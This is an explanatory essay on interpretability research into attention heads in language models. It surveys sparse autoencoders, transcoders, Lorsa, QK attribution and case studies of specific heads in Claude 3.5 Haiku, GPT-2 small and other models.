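The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the word "superposition" only for cases in which a network represents more features than it has units or dimensions. A head can do several jobs without meeting this definition. For example, a head with 64 dimensions could use ten of them to copy names and another ten to complete acronyms, which would make it polysemantic without any overlap between features. Evidence for attention superposition therefore has to come from comparing heads with some other way of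 dividing up the same computation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most attempts at such a division build on the sparse autoencoder. Researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the vector x at that place for every token.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The k-th number, fₖ, is the activation of feature k.
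3. A decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Σₖ fₖ dₖ + c, where dₖ is a direction of length 1 that belongs to feature k and c is a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ as small as possible. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them.
5. A person or another model reads the passages in which each feature is most active and writes a label for it.

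Some versions drop the penalty on active features and keep only the K largest activations for each token. In either case, the full set of directions is called a dictionary.

An example in two dimensions shows how a dictionary can hold more features than there are dimensions. Three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then x is (2, 0). The products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, then x is (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. The method therefore works best when only a few of the possible features are present at a time.

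The average number of active features per token and the reconstruction error together summarise how well a dictionary fits a model. Allowing more active features usually lowers the error, so a fair comparison of two dictionaries must hold one of these numbers fixed.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest way to apply this to attention is to train an autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A layer's output is the sum of what each head contributes from each earlier position, so a feature's activation can also be split by head and position. Kissane and colleagues found that several heads contributed to some features.

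Kissane and colleagues also revised the standard account of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle. Earlier research had shown that the model uses the position of the repeated name, but had not settled how it represents that position. They found features for whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". ACC++ later found a similar signal, "second item in a parallel pair", in the same model.

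Anthropic's interpretability team also tried such autoencoders and found them only moderately useful. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from April 2025, explains that the features aren't tied to particular heads, because the heads' contributions change from prompt to prompt. The features also show where a layer wrote something but not which position it read from, and they don't help explain why the heads attended to that position.

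### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues preferred a design called a multi-token transcoder, which includes the movement of information between positions. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing that input. In this version, an encoder computes feature activations at every position. Each feature has a learned weight for each head in the original layer, and these weights combine the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature. The transcoder uses this pattern to move the feature's activation to later positions, where a decoder converts it into the predicted output.

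The weights on heads can be negative, so a feature can have an attention pattern that no head has. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on "dogs" and 0.4 on "The", while another puts 0.4 on "The" and 0.6 on the current token. Subtracting the second pattern from the first gives 0.6 on "dogs", 0 on "The" and −0.6 on the current token. The researchers often saw features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. They did not know what these features were for, but suggested a comparison with edge detectors in vision.

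Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to whatever was surprising in its context, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s, or the first place where a repeating pattern in computer code broke. This feature is fairly abstract, since it covers both numbers and code and corresponds to no particular word. A second feature tracked whether a text's negative sentiment was about to reverse. There were also many induction features, which relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew were induction heads.

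To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second set of transcoders in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, these transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens with no obvious connection. The team called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

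The "moderate" rating seems right. A transcoder that is allowed to combine heads can do everything the restricted version can, so it should fit at least as well in any model. The size of the gap and the loss of clear patterns are therefore better evidence than the existence of a gap. But the transcoder builds attention patterns in the same way as the toy model of attention superposition, so a good fit may be partly due to the method.

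In a second experiment, the researchers looked for behaviours that extend over several layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, which hold what each head extracts from a position before attention moves it. They trained one on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both layers together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

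This is significant evidence that the two layers represent some of the same things, but it is less clear that they share a computation, because both read the same residual stream. If heads in layers 4 and 10 both use the information that a token is a surname, a joint dictionary needs only one feature for it, while two separate dictionaries need one each, even if the heads then do unrelated things. The team chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so other pairs might have less in common.

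The same update gives a reason to doubt that attention divides neatly into separate behaviours. When the researchers clustered features by the heads they used, the cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range. They had expected two distinct groups, with many small clusters for narrow rules and a few large ones for general copying, because a rule such as "after 'keep' and 'in', raise 'mind'" requires moving only one dimension of information, while copying requires moving many. If this result holds more generally, the boundaries between attention behaviours are partly a matter of convention.

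### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues took the opposite approach and replaced each attention layer with a much larger one made of simpler heads. They called it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. An original head in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 dimensions with which to read and write. A Lorsa head reads along one direction, w_v, and writes along one direction, w_o, so a single number describes its activity at position i:

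zᵢ = Σⱼ A(i, j) (w_v · xⱼ)

The head then adds zᵢ w_o to the layer's output. Only the heads with the largest values of z contribute at each token. Training makes the layer's output approximate that of the original layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
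| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

As the last row shows, groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one full-size QK circuit. He et al. tried to simplify the QK circuits too, but performance dropped. Lorsa heads are therefore only partly separate in where they attend, although each is separate in what it moves. Heads in the same group often have related functions, but in some groups the researchers saw no clear connection.

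Many of the resulting heads are narrower versions of familiar ones. The Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M include ones for induction on last names, induction in Italian, years of birth and death, and Apple and its products. One performs induction only for the word "you" and corresponds almost equally to two of the original heads in layer 5. About 25 percent of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads like this. This supports attention superposition, but it also implies that most Lorsa heads belong mainly to one original head.

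He et al. compared Lorsa heads with features from sparse autoencoders of the same size by measuring how well automatic descriptions fitted them. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about as well in the other 15. So Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as autoencoder features, and their advantage is that each one also shows which tokens it read.

To complete "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B has to bring both numbers to the final position. In the Lorsa version, three heads do this for 36. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Each condition is easy to put into words, but people don't use categories like "ends in 4, 5 or 6" when they add.

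Other Lorsa heads in the same model each attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or terms of service, from every later position in a sentence. He et al. hypothesize that these heads keep the topic available to guide later predictions.

Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, which wastes most of the computation. The method also decomposes one layer at a time, so it can't find behaviours that several layers share. The researchers also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads that work together like the two steps of the induction circuit, where one head's output guides another's attention.

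### Why a head attends where it does

Multi-token transcoders take the original heads' attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the heads attend where they do. For a multiple-choice question, that leaves out nearly everything that needs explaining, because the model only has to attend to the right option and copy its letter.

The Anthropic team first trained features to reproduce the attention scores. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the fit, and adding more did not improve it. Some were quite specific, such as features for induction on surnames, syllables in words that begin with C or K, and words for directions. But the method could not match the original attention patterns with a reasonably small number of active features.

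Kamath and colleagues obtained better results with a simpler idea, QK attribution, which is the method behind their "Aunt Sally" trace. It expands the attention score in terms of features from sparse autoencoders. Write the residual stream at the two positions as

xᵢ = Σₐ fₐ dₐ + rᵢ  and  xⱼ = Σ_b g_b d_b + rⱼ

where f and g are feature activations, the d's are feature directions, and r is everything else: a constant term and the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting these into score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ and multiplying out gives

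score(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms that contain rᵢ or rⱼ

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. For an example, take the variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", in which the text breaks off after the second "Mary" and Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sue". Suppose a head at the second "Mary" is scoring the token "Sue", and that each position has two features. The numbers here are invented:

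| Feature at "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Activations | Weight through W_QK | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | follows "Mary" | 2 × 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | follows "Mary" | 1 × 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| name of an aunt or uncle | name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The total is 5.0, mostly from the match on the token "Mary", with a smaller part from the match on being an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues found only weak contributions from the mixed pairs in the real model, too. So no single pair of directions could account for the head's attention, which is consistent with the trouble that both Anthropic's first attempt and Lorsa had with simple QK circuits.

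If an experimenter removes the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sue", the score in the example falls to 3.0. The effect on attention depends on the other tokens' scores. If the only competitor has a score of 4.0, the weight on "Sue" drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If the competitor's score is −4.0, the weight barely changes. QK attribution explains scores, but the researchers still have to look by hand for what keeps a head from attending to other tokens.

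To use the method, Kamath and colleagues also had to know which heads carried a given feature from one position to another. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They avoided this problem by training an autoencoder at every layer, so that each link in their traces crosses only one layer of attention.

### What the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku add

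The "Aunt Sally" trace shows that many separate factors can contribute to one attention score. One is the heads' general tendency to attend to names, which was the same whatever was at the position they wrote to. Kamath and colleagues consider even this account greatly oversimplified. It also leaves out the effect of distance, which should matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

In the French example, where the model supplies the opposite of "petit", the heads combined the "opposite" feature with adjective features at the word they read. Suppressing the adjective features had an effect similar to suppressing the "opposite" feature, but weaker. The heads' attention therefore depends on a signal that the task calls for an opposite, so they don't simply invert any word they read. This signal is a feature that researchers can find and change.

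The multiple-choice example is the most useful of these cases but the least complete. The heads that copied the letter generally tended to attend to tokens with the "correct answer" feature, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers moved the feature from option B to option A or C, the model's answer changed to match, so the feature guides the choice.

The feature's meaning is harder to establish. It seemed to arise from features for "1945" as the end of the Second World War combined with features for the question itself. But its origins could not be followed further, because most of the information arriving from other tokens was in the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct. "Correct answer" could mean that the option is true, that it fits the question, or that a person would expect it to be marked as correct.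 For a question about 1945, all three apply to the same option, so the intervention would have the same result whichever one the feature represents. The two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge* present the same ambiguity. Separating the meanings would require questions that most people get wrong.

The concordance and discordance heads respond to plausible and implausible statements. Scaling the output of just one such head reversed the model's answer about the banana. For sums, the relevant feature was for numbers separated by intervals of five. Given "18+5=23", this feature interacted with the "5", and the heads registered a match. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the model added 18 and 5 first. As with Lorsa's "36", the model gets an ordinary arithmetic answer with the help of a grouping from a different task, in this case counting in fives.

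### How far features depend on the dictionary

These traces describe a model using features from a second network that researchers trained. If they change the size of the dictionary, the penalty on active features or the training target, they may get different features from the same model. A small dictionary might have a single feature for the names of aunts and uncles, while a larger one has a feature for each. Both could reconstruct the activations well, so good reconstruction doesn't show how finely the model itself divides up relatives.

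Jermyn and colleagues came across this dependence in their experiments. They compared two sets of features from the same model, one that a transcoder had learned for moving information and one that an autoencoder had learned only for reconstruction. When they moved the autoencoder features through single heads, the results were substantially harder to interpret, and many features attended very broadly or had several unrelated meanings. They concluded that where a head attends and what it moves are probably connected, and that a dictionary should take both into account.

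The penalty on active features can also produce concepts that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents each animal by attributes such as furry, small and domestic, and later layers read only these attributes. The vector for a cat is then a sum of several directions. An autoencoder penalized for every active feature can lower its loss by using a single "cat" feature for this sum, even though no part of the model uses cat as a concept. QK attribution would not expose the mistake, because a head that attends to furry things would give the "cat" feature a high score. A researcher would have to notice that the head gave similar scores to "rabbit" and "hamster".

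Labels add another source of error. For each Lorsa head, He and colleagues collected the 16 tokens with the highest activations from a large sample of text. A label based on these tokens may not fit weaker activations. It can also miss what a unit does with its input. Cammarata describes a language model neuron that responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have several unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" would come next, but the labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

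The dictionary also leaves out part of the original activations. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much this matters by replacing activations in a running model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. This was the effect of one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a whole computation requires many. The estimate applies to the autoencoders of 2024 and relies on extrapolated scaling curves. But He et al. (2025) found that Lorsa and ordinary autoencoders tend to fail on the same tokens and in similar directions. The missing part is therefore not just random noise, and it may contain structure that methods of this type can't easily capture.

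For these reasons, failing to find a feature in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Finding one is better evidence that the model has it, particularly when changing the feature alters the model's behaviour in the expected way. Even then, the experiment supports a claim about only one direction on the prompts tested, and the feature's label is a guess about how far that claim holds beyond them.

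The Anthropic team that did much of this work no longer has full decomposition as its main aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because there is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, and because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

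### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that trained dictionaries had been unnecessary for much of this work, because the neurons in MLP layers are mostly interpretable as they are. Cammarata's essay, presented as a working hypothesis, begins with image models. The best-known example of a neuron thought to detect unrelated things responded to both cats and cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both.

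Cammarata's more general explanation is that neurons gradually come to respond to more things as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary without this history. In image models that Cammarata trained at different sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This would help anyone studying ontologies, because the fineness of the categories would be a property of the model, whereas in a sparse autoencoder it depends partly on the size a researcher chose.

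The technical evidence comes mostly from language models. Tigges and colleagues studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in its expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier in the year, Arora and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

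Others think this does not change much. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since neurons that are readable individually can still perform a computation together that nobody can follow.

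Researchers can describe a neuron's behaviour by ranking passages on a single number, because a neuron always writes the same vector in varying amounts. This works less well for attention heads. A head can write in many directions, its QK and OV circuits may respond to different things, and its output depends on every token it can attend to. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons.

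The residual stream may also have more superposition than the MLP neurons. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. If so, heads still have to read their inputs from a vector in which many features overlap, even if every neuron that wrote to it had one clear meaning.

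Interpretable neurons could still help explain attention, because their outputs are part of the residual stream that heads read. In QK attribution, a researcher could use the neurons' own output vectors instead of an autoencoder's features. These vectors would reconstruct the neurons' share of the stream exactly, and no second network would influence the choice of concepts. However, the sums would have far more terms, and the contributions of earlier heads would still need to be decomposed some other way.

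The same approach seems hard to apply inside a head. The factoring of W_OV gives each head 64 or 128 intermediate numbers, which somewhat resemble neurons, but nothing in the computation gives any one of them a meaning of its own. Rotating these numbers in the first factor and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the head's output exactly the same. MLP neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. To divide a head with several jobs into parts, researchers therefore have to choose their own criterion, such as sparsity or perpendicular singular vectors, and the parts they find will depend on that choice.

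## What heads do across ordinary text

The methods described so far start from a head's weights, a trained dictionary, or a chosen prompt such as the one about Aunt Sally. Researchers can also run a model on a large sample of ordinary text and look at what a head attends to and writes. They don't need a hypothesis in advance and may find behaviour nobody would have thought to test for.

### Attention patterns as evidence

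Much of this research began with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the history of the research in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported heads in BERT that linked verbs to their direct objects ("baked" to "cake") and others that linked pronouns to nouns ("her" to "lawyer"). Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found in *Attention Head Specialization* that syntactic heads like these emerge in BERT as the amount of training data increases.

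Several studies from 2019 gave reasons to doubt that such patterns explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe errors. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model uses. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only interventions can show whether an explanation is faithful. Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that removing most of them made little difference, and that the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the important ones.

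An attention weight of 0.9 has almost no effect if W_OV turns that token's vector into something close to zero, which happens often. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing to move still has to attend somewhere, and many heads then attend to the first token of the text. A survey of heads therefore has to cover what they write as well as where they attend.

### Every head in GPT-2 small

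In 2024, researchers inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by hand. They had already trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. For each head, they took the ten features it wrote most strongly, read passages in which those features were active, and looked for something the features had in common.

The features became more abstract up to the tenth of the twelve layers, then less abstract. Heads in the first few layers mostly dealt with single words and short phrases. One head in the eighth layer dealt with the language of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "we believe". The last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments.

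All ten features were related for only 14 of the heads, one of which seemed to copy prepositions. The researchers concluded that more than 90 percent of the heads do at least two things, though such heads may still be interpretable. One head in the eleventh layer, for example, wrote features for repeating whole numbers and for completing web addresses. When the researchers ablated the heads in that layer one by one, this head stood out on both tasks.

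The survey also distinguished two induction heads in the sixth layer that had looked like duplicates. One mostly needed a match of at least two tokens. When the researchers altered the text so that only one token matched, that head's average attention to the right place fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's remained around 0.45.

How many heads count as polysemantic depends on what counts as a separate job. For one head, all ten features examined tracked the subject of a passage and promoted related words. The researchers classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but noted that it could equally have the single job of tracking context. A sample of ten features can show that a head has several jobs, but if all ten are related, the sample is too small to rule out other jobs.

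Evidence from machine translation also suggests that heads with several roles are common enough to matter. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads attend to several relations between words, or improve translations when their attention to those relations is strengthened. Some helped with unrelated linguistic problems in different language pairs.

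### A rhyme head and a head with three jobs

In the most detailed study of this kind, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows the passages in which a head is most active, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tool can also break down attention scores with QK attributions and run the model on sentences the user types in. The researchers describe four heads, each harder to interpret than the one before.

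One induction head matches sounds. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't occurred before, so an induction head that matches identical tokens would find nothing. The attention score came mainly from a feature at "gleam" for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in any induction head, the OV circuit copies the attended token, which here makes a line break more likely. "Rhyme head" is the natural label, although the head predicts the line breaks after rhyming words rather than the words themselves.

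If the feature labels are accurate, the head may be matching vowels rather than strict rhymes, since both labels mention only a vowel. It might match "dream" with "green" as readily as with "gleam". Luger and colleagues also found induction heads in Haiku that match words with their translations or opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, and "aunt" with "uncle".

Research on how Haiku decides where to break lines had already identified another head, in an early layer. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with heads that count characters, computes the width of the line. On ordinary text, the head also attends between parts of years and long words. Haiku's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the other three digits, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". In long words that are split, such as "interpretability",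 it attends from "ability" to "interpret". Few of the examples the researchers looked at fell outside these three behaviours.

The head's three behaviours could be seen as one job, since in each case the head connects a token with something that the token continues. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. In all three, the examples formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. The researchers treat such clusters as a hint, because a visible difference between vectors may not affect attention, but with the token patterns as further evidence, they were fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test would be to build three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

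When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Both the examples and the QK attributions had suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. A label such as "joins the two parts of a year" would therefore be right for 987 of these 1,000 years and wrong for the last 13, even though no ordinary concept of a year has a boundary after 1986.

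Luger and colleagues don't know whether this head's jobs also involve superposition. They suspect that attention superposition occurs but have no confirmed example in a real language model, so the evidence from transcoders and Lorsa is still indirect.

### Two heads without a ready name

In multiple-choice questions, some of Haiku's heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature and copy its letter. Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. Principal component analysis did not separate these examples into groups, because they formed one continuous cloud.

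QK attributions showed more of a pattern. The OV circuit always copied something from the token it read. The head attended to content that the model had in some way marked as relevant, when the model was about to produce matching content. This happened in multiple-choice questions, in a function that classified sentiment, and in a dialogue between two speakers. Each case involved a different set of features, so the head might have one general job or many similar ones.

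To decide between these, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave nearly the same result. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other kinds of text. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar ones. The same calculation for the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, found only other features for years. This is good evidence that the answer-selection head responds to different kinds of relevance in the same way. The "correct answer" feature, as this head uses it, therefore marks the option due to be mentioned next, whether or not that option is true.

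English has no word for this grouping. People think of the right answer to a question and whose turn it is to speak as separate ideas, and have little reason to put them together. The nearest phrase might be "whatever is relevant and about to come up again", but that could apply to almost any act of copying. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and, without a precise description, can't check the rest for exceptions.

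The fourth head mainly attends between places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others.

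The explanation is in the QK circuit. Luger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the head's query vectors for countries and its key vectors for cities, after subtracting each set's average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The average was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relation.

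The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention only because the local cities score lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four local cities gets a score of −2 and the foreign city gets 0. If no other token competes, the softmax function gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each local city 0.09. Nothing in this calculation represents "foreign". The head only has to detect what belongs to the country and give it a low score, so the researchers call its behaviour same-set suppression. The closest everyday expression is "odd one out", but that describes one item in relation to a group, whereas this head compares each item with the place at the current position.

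On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's most active examples have nothing to do with places, and others link places in the same region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added features for Zambia to the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. But when they used the 51 other African countries, the median was only 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia isn't enough to produce strong attention. Luger and colleagues think same-set suppression is real but only part of what the head does, even with places.

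### Scoring heads against lists of words

A survey can also start from a human category and look for heads whose outputs relate to it. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) did this with the unembedding matrix, which has one direction for each token. They recorded a head's outputs on a set of prompts and looked for a few tokens whose directions could best reproduce all of these outputs. Their algorithm adds one token at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction best matches the part of the outputs not yet reproduced.

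For one head in the open model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For another they were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton", which the researchers labelled "Politics", although "things in the news" would fit about as well. To rank heads for a category, the algorithm uses only words from a list, such as colour names. A head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that these words account for.

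Basile and colleagues then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing 8 of Mistral's heads, or 0.8 percent, made the model noticeably worse at quiz questions whose answer was a country, while its other answers worsened more slowly. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from the captions. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. Changing randomly chosen heads in the same layers, as a control, had much less effect.

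These heads can clearly influence whether a model mentions colours. It is less clear that the model depends on them to do so, because reversing a head's output is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head normally makes "pink" more likely, reversing its output makes "pink" less likely, which could suppress the word even if other components would have supplied it with the head removed.

The most informative result is that when Basile and colleagues reversed the heads they had selected for recognising digits, LLaVA also became worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. These heads therefore matter for more than the images the researchers used to find them. But the method depends on word lists, so it would miss a head for relevant content, which would have no list. Basile and colleagues also acknowledge that an incomplete list can favour the wrong heads.

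### Predictable and context-specific heads

Another approach needs neither labels nor word lists. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far a head's behaviour departs from its own average. For a head at token s, their prediction of its output is

predicted output = Σₜ Â(t) μₜ, where Â(t) = W(s, t) / Σᵤ W(s, u)

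Both sums run over the tokens in the current text. W(s, t) is the head's average attention from s to t across a large sample of text, counting only cases where t is present, and μₜ is the average vector the head would output from t. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the real output and the prediction.

Suppose a head's average attention from "Aunt" is 0.3 to "the" and 0.1 to "Sally". In a text with only these two tokens, the predicted weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If an induction head puts 0.95 on "Sally" because that name followed "Aunt" earlier, the averages don't capture this effect of the particular text. The prediction also doesn't depend on word order.

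For their survey of GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues first averaged each head's outputs for every type of token and then compared the result with the average prediction. The 20 heads with the largest deviations were the following:

| Group | Heads | What they move |
|---|---|---|
| Position heads | 5 | The position of the token they attend to |
| Name movers | 5 | Names, as in the sentences about Mary and John |
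| Content movers | 4 | The topic of the document, or material from set constructions such as "as … as one can" |
| Induction heads | 3 | Whatever followed an earlier match |
| No confident description | 3 | Unknown |

The content movers are new, and the evidence for them is limited. For the one that moves topics, the researchers decoded its eight largest deviations into words, and all eight matched the document's topic. The researchers don't claim that any of these four descriptions is complete. The position heads show that a head can depend heavily on context even if it has nothing to do with meaning.

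The heads with the smallest deviations also have recognisable jobs, such as attending to the previous token or detecting repeated tokens. The output of a previous-token head is hard to predict in any one text, but over many texts it averages out to the words that usually come before a given token, which the prediction already includes. These heads still matter, because induction heads and name movers rely on them. Adler and colleagues suggest that heads generally divide the work this way, with some marking every position by the same rule and later ones looking up the marks needed for the present text.

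### Heads that are active together

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) borrowed methods from neuroscience to study all of a model's heads as a network. They measured two kinds of connection between heads. Structural connectivity is computed from the weights and is high when one head writes in directions that a later head can read. Functional connectivity is measured by running the model on varied text and is high when two heads produce large outputs at the same tokens. They then used an algorithm to sort the heads into communities that tend to be active together.

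Earlier work had linked 26 heads in GPT-2 small to sentences like the one about Mary and John, and had sorted them into seven roles. The researchers tested the method on these heads by comparing their roles with the communities, using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The score was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 in a copy of the model with random weights. A second measure, the share of heads that fell into the main community for their role, was higher, at 0.81 to 0.85, but it was already 0.70 with random weights.

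Heads with the same role tend to be active together, even on text that has nothing to do with the task. The method can't reveal what that role is, because it records only the size of each head's output, not its direction. Two heads that are active on the same tokens might produce entirely different outputs, or might both be responding to the same earlier component. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to choose groups of heads for causal experiments. So far they have used it only to recover known structure, and it leaves out the MLP layers.

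The same analysis gave quite different networks for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which have the same number of layers and heads. Functional connectivity followed structural connectivity most closely in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 and in the early layers of Pythia.

### Automatic descriptions and their limits

A large model has too many heads to inspect by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to describe the components of other language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews these methods. Usually, researchers show a model the passages that activate a component most strongly and ask it to label the component, as they do with autoencoder features.

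Researchers can check a description in several ways. In simulation, another model reads the description and predicts how active the component will be at each token. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2023 on the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers can also compare the component's activity on passages that do and don't fit the description, or change the component and test whether the model's output shifts as the description implies. People can also judge the descriptions directly. These checks can give different results. Descriptions based on the passages where a component is most active usually predict what activates it better than they predict its effect on the output.

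Feldhus and Kopf list only two methods for attention heads. The first, MAPS, works from the weights. The second starts from an MLP neuron that promotes a particular word, finds the heads that activate it, and asks GPT-4 to describe when they do so. Simulation is also harder for heads because their activity isn't a single number per token.

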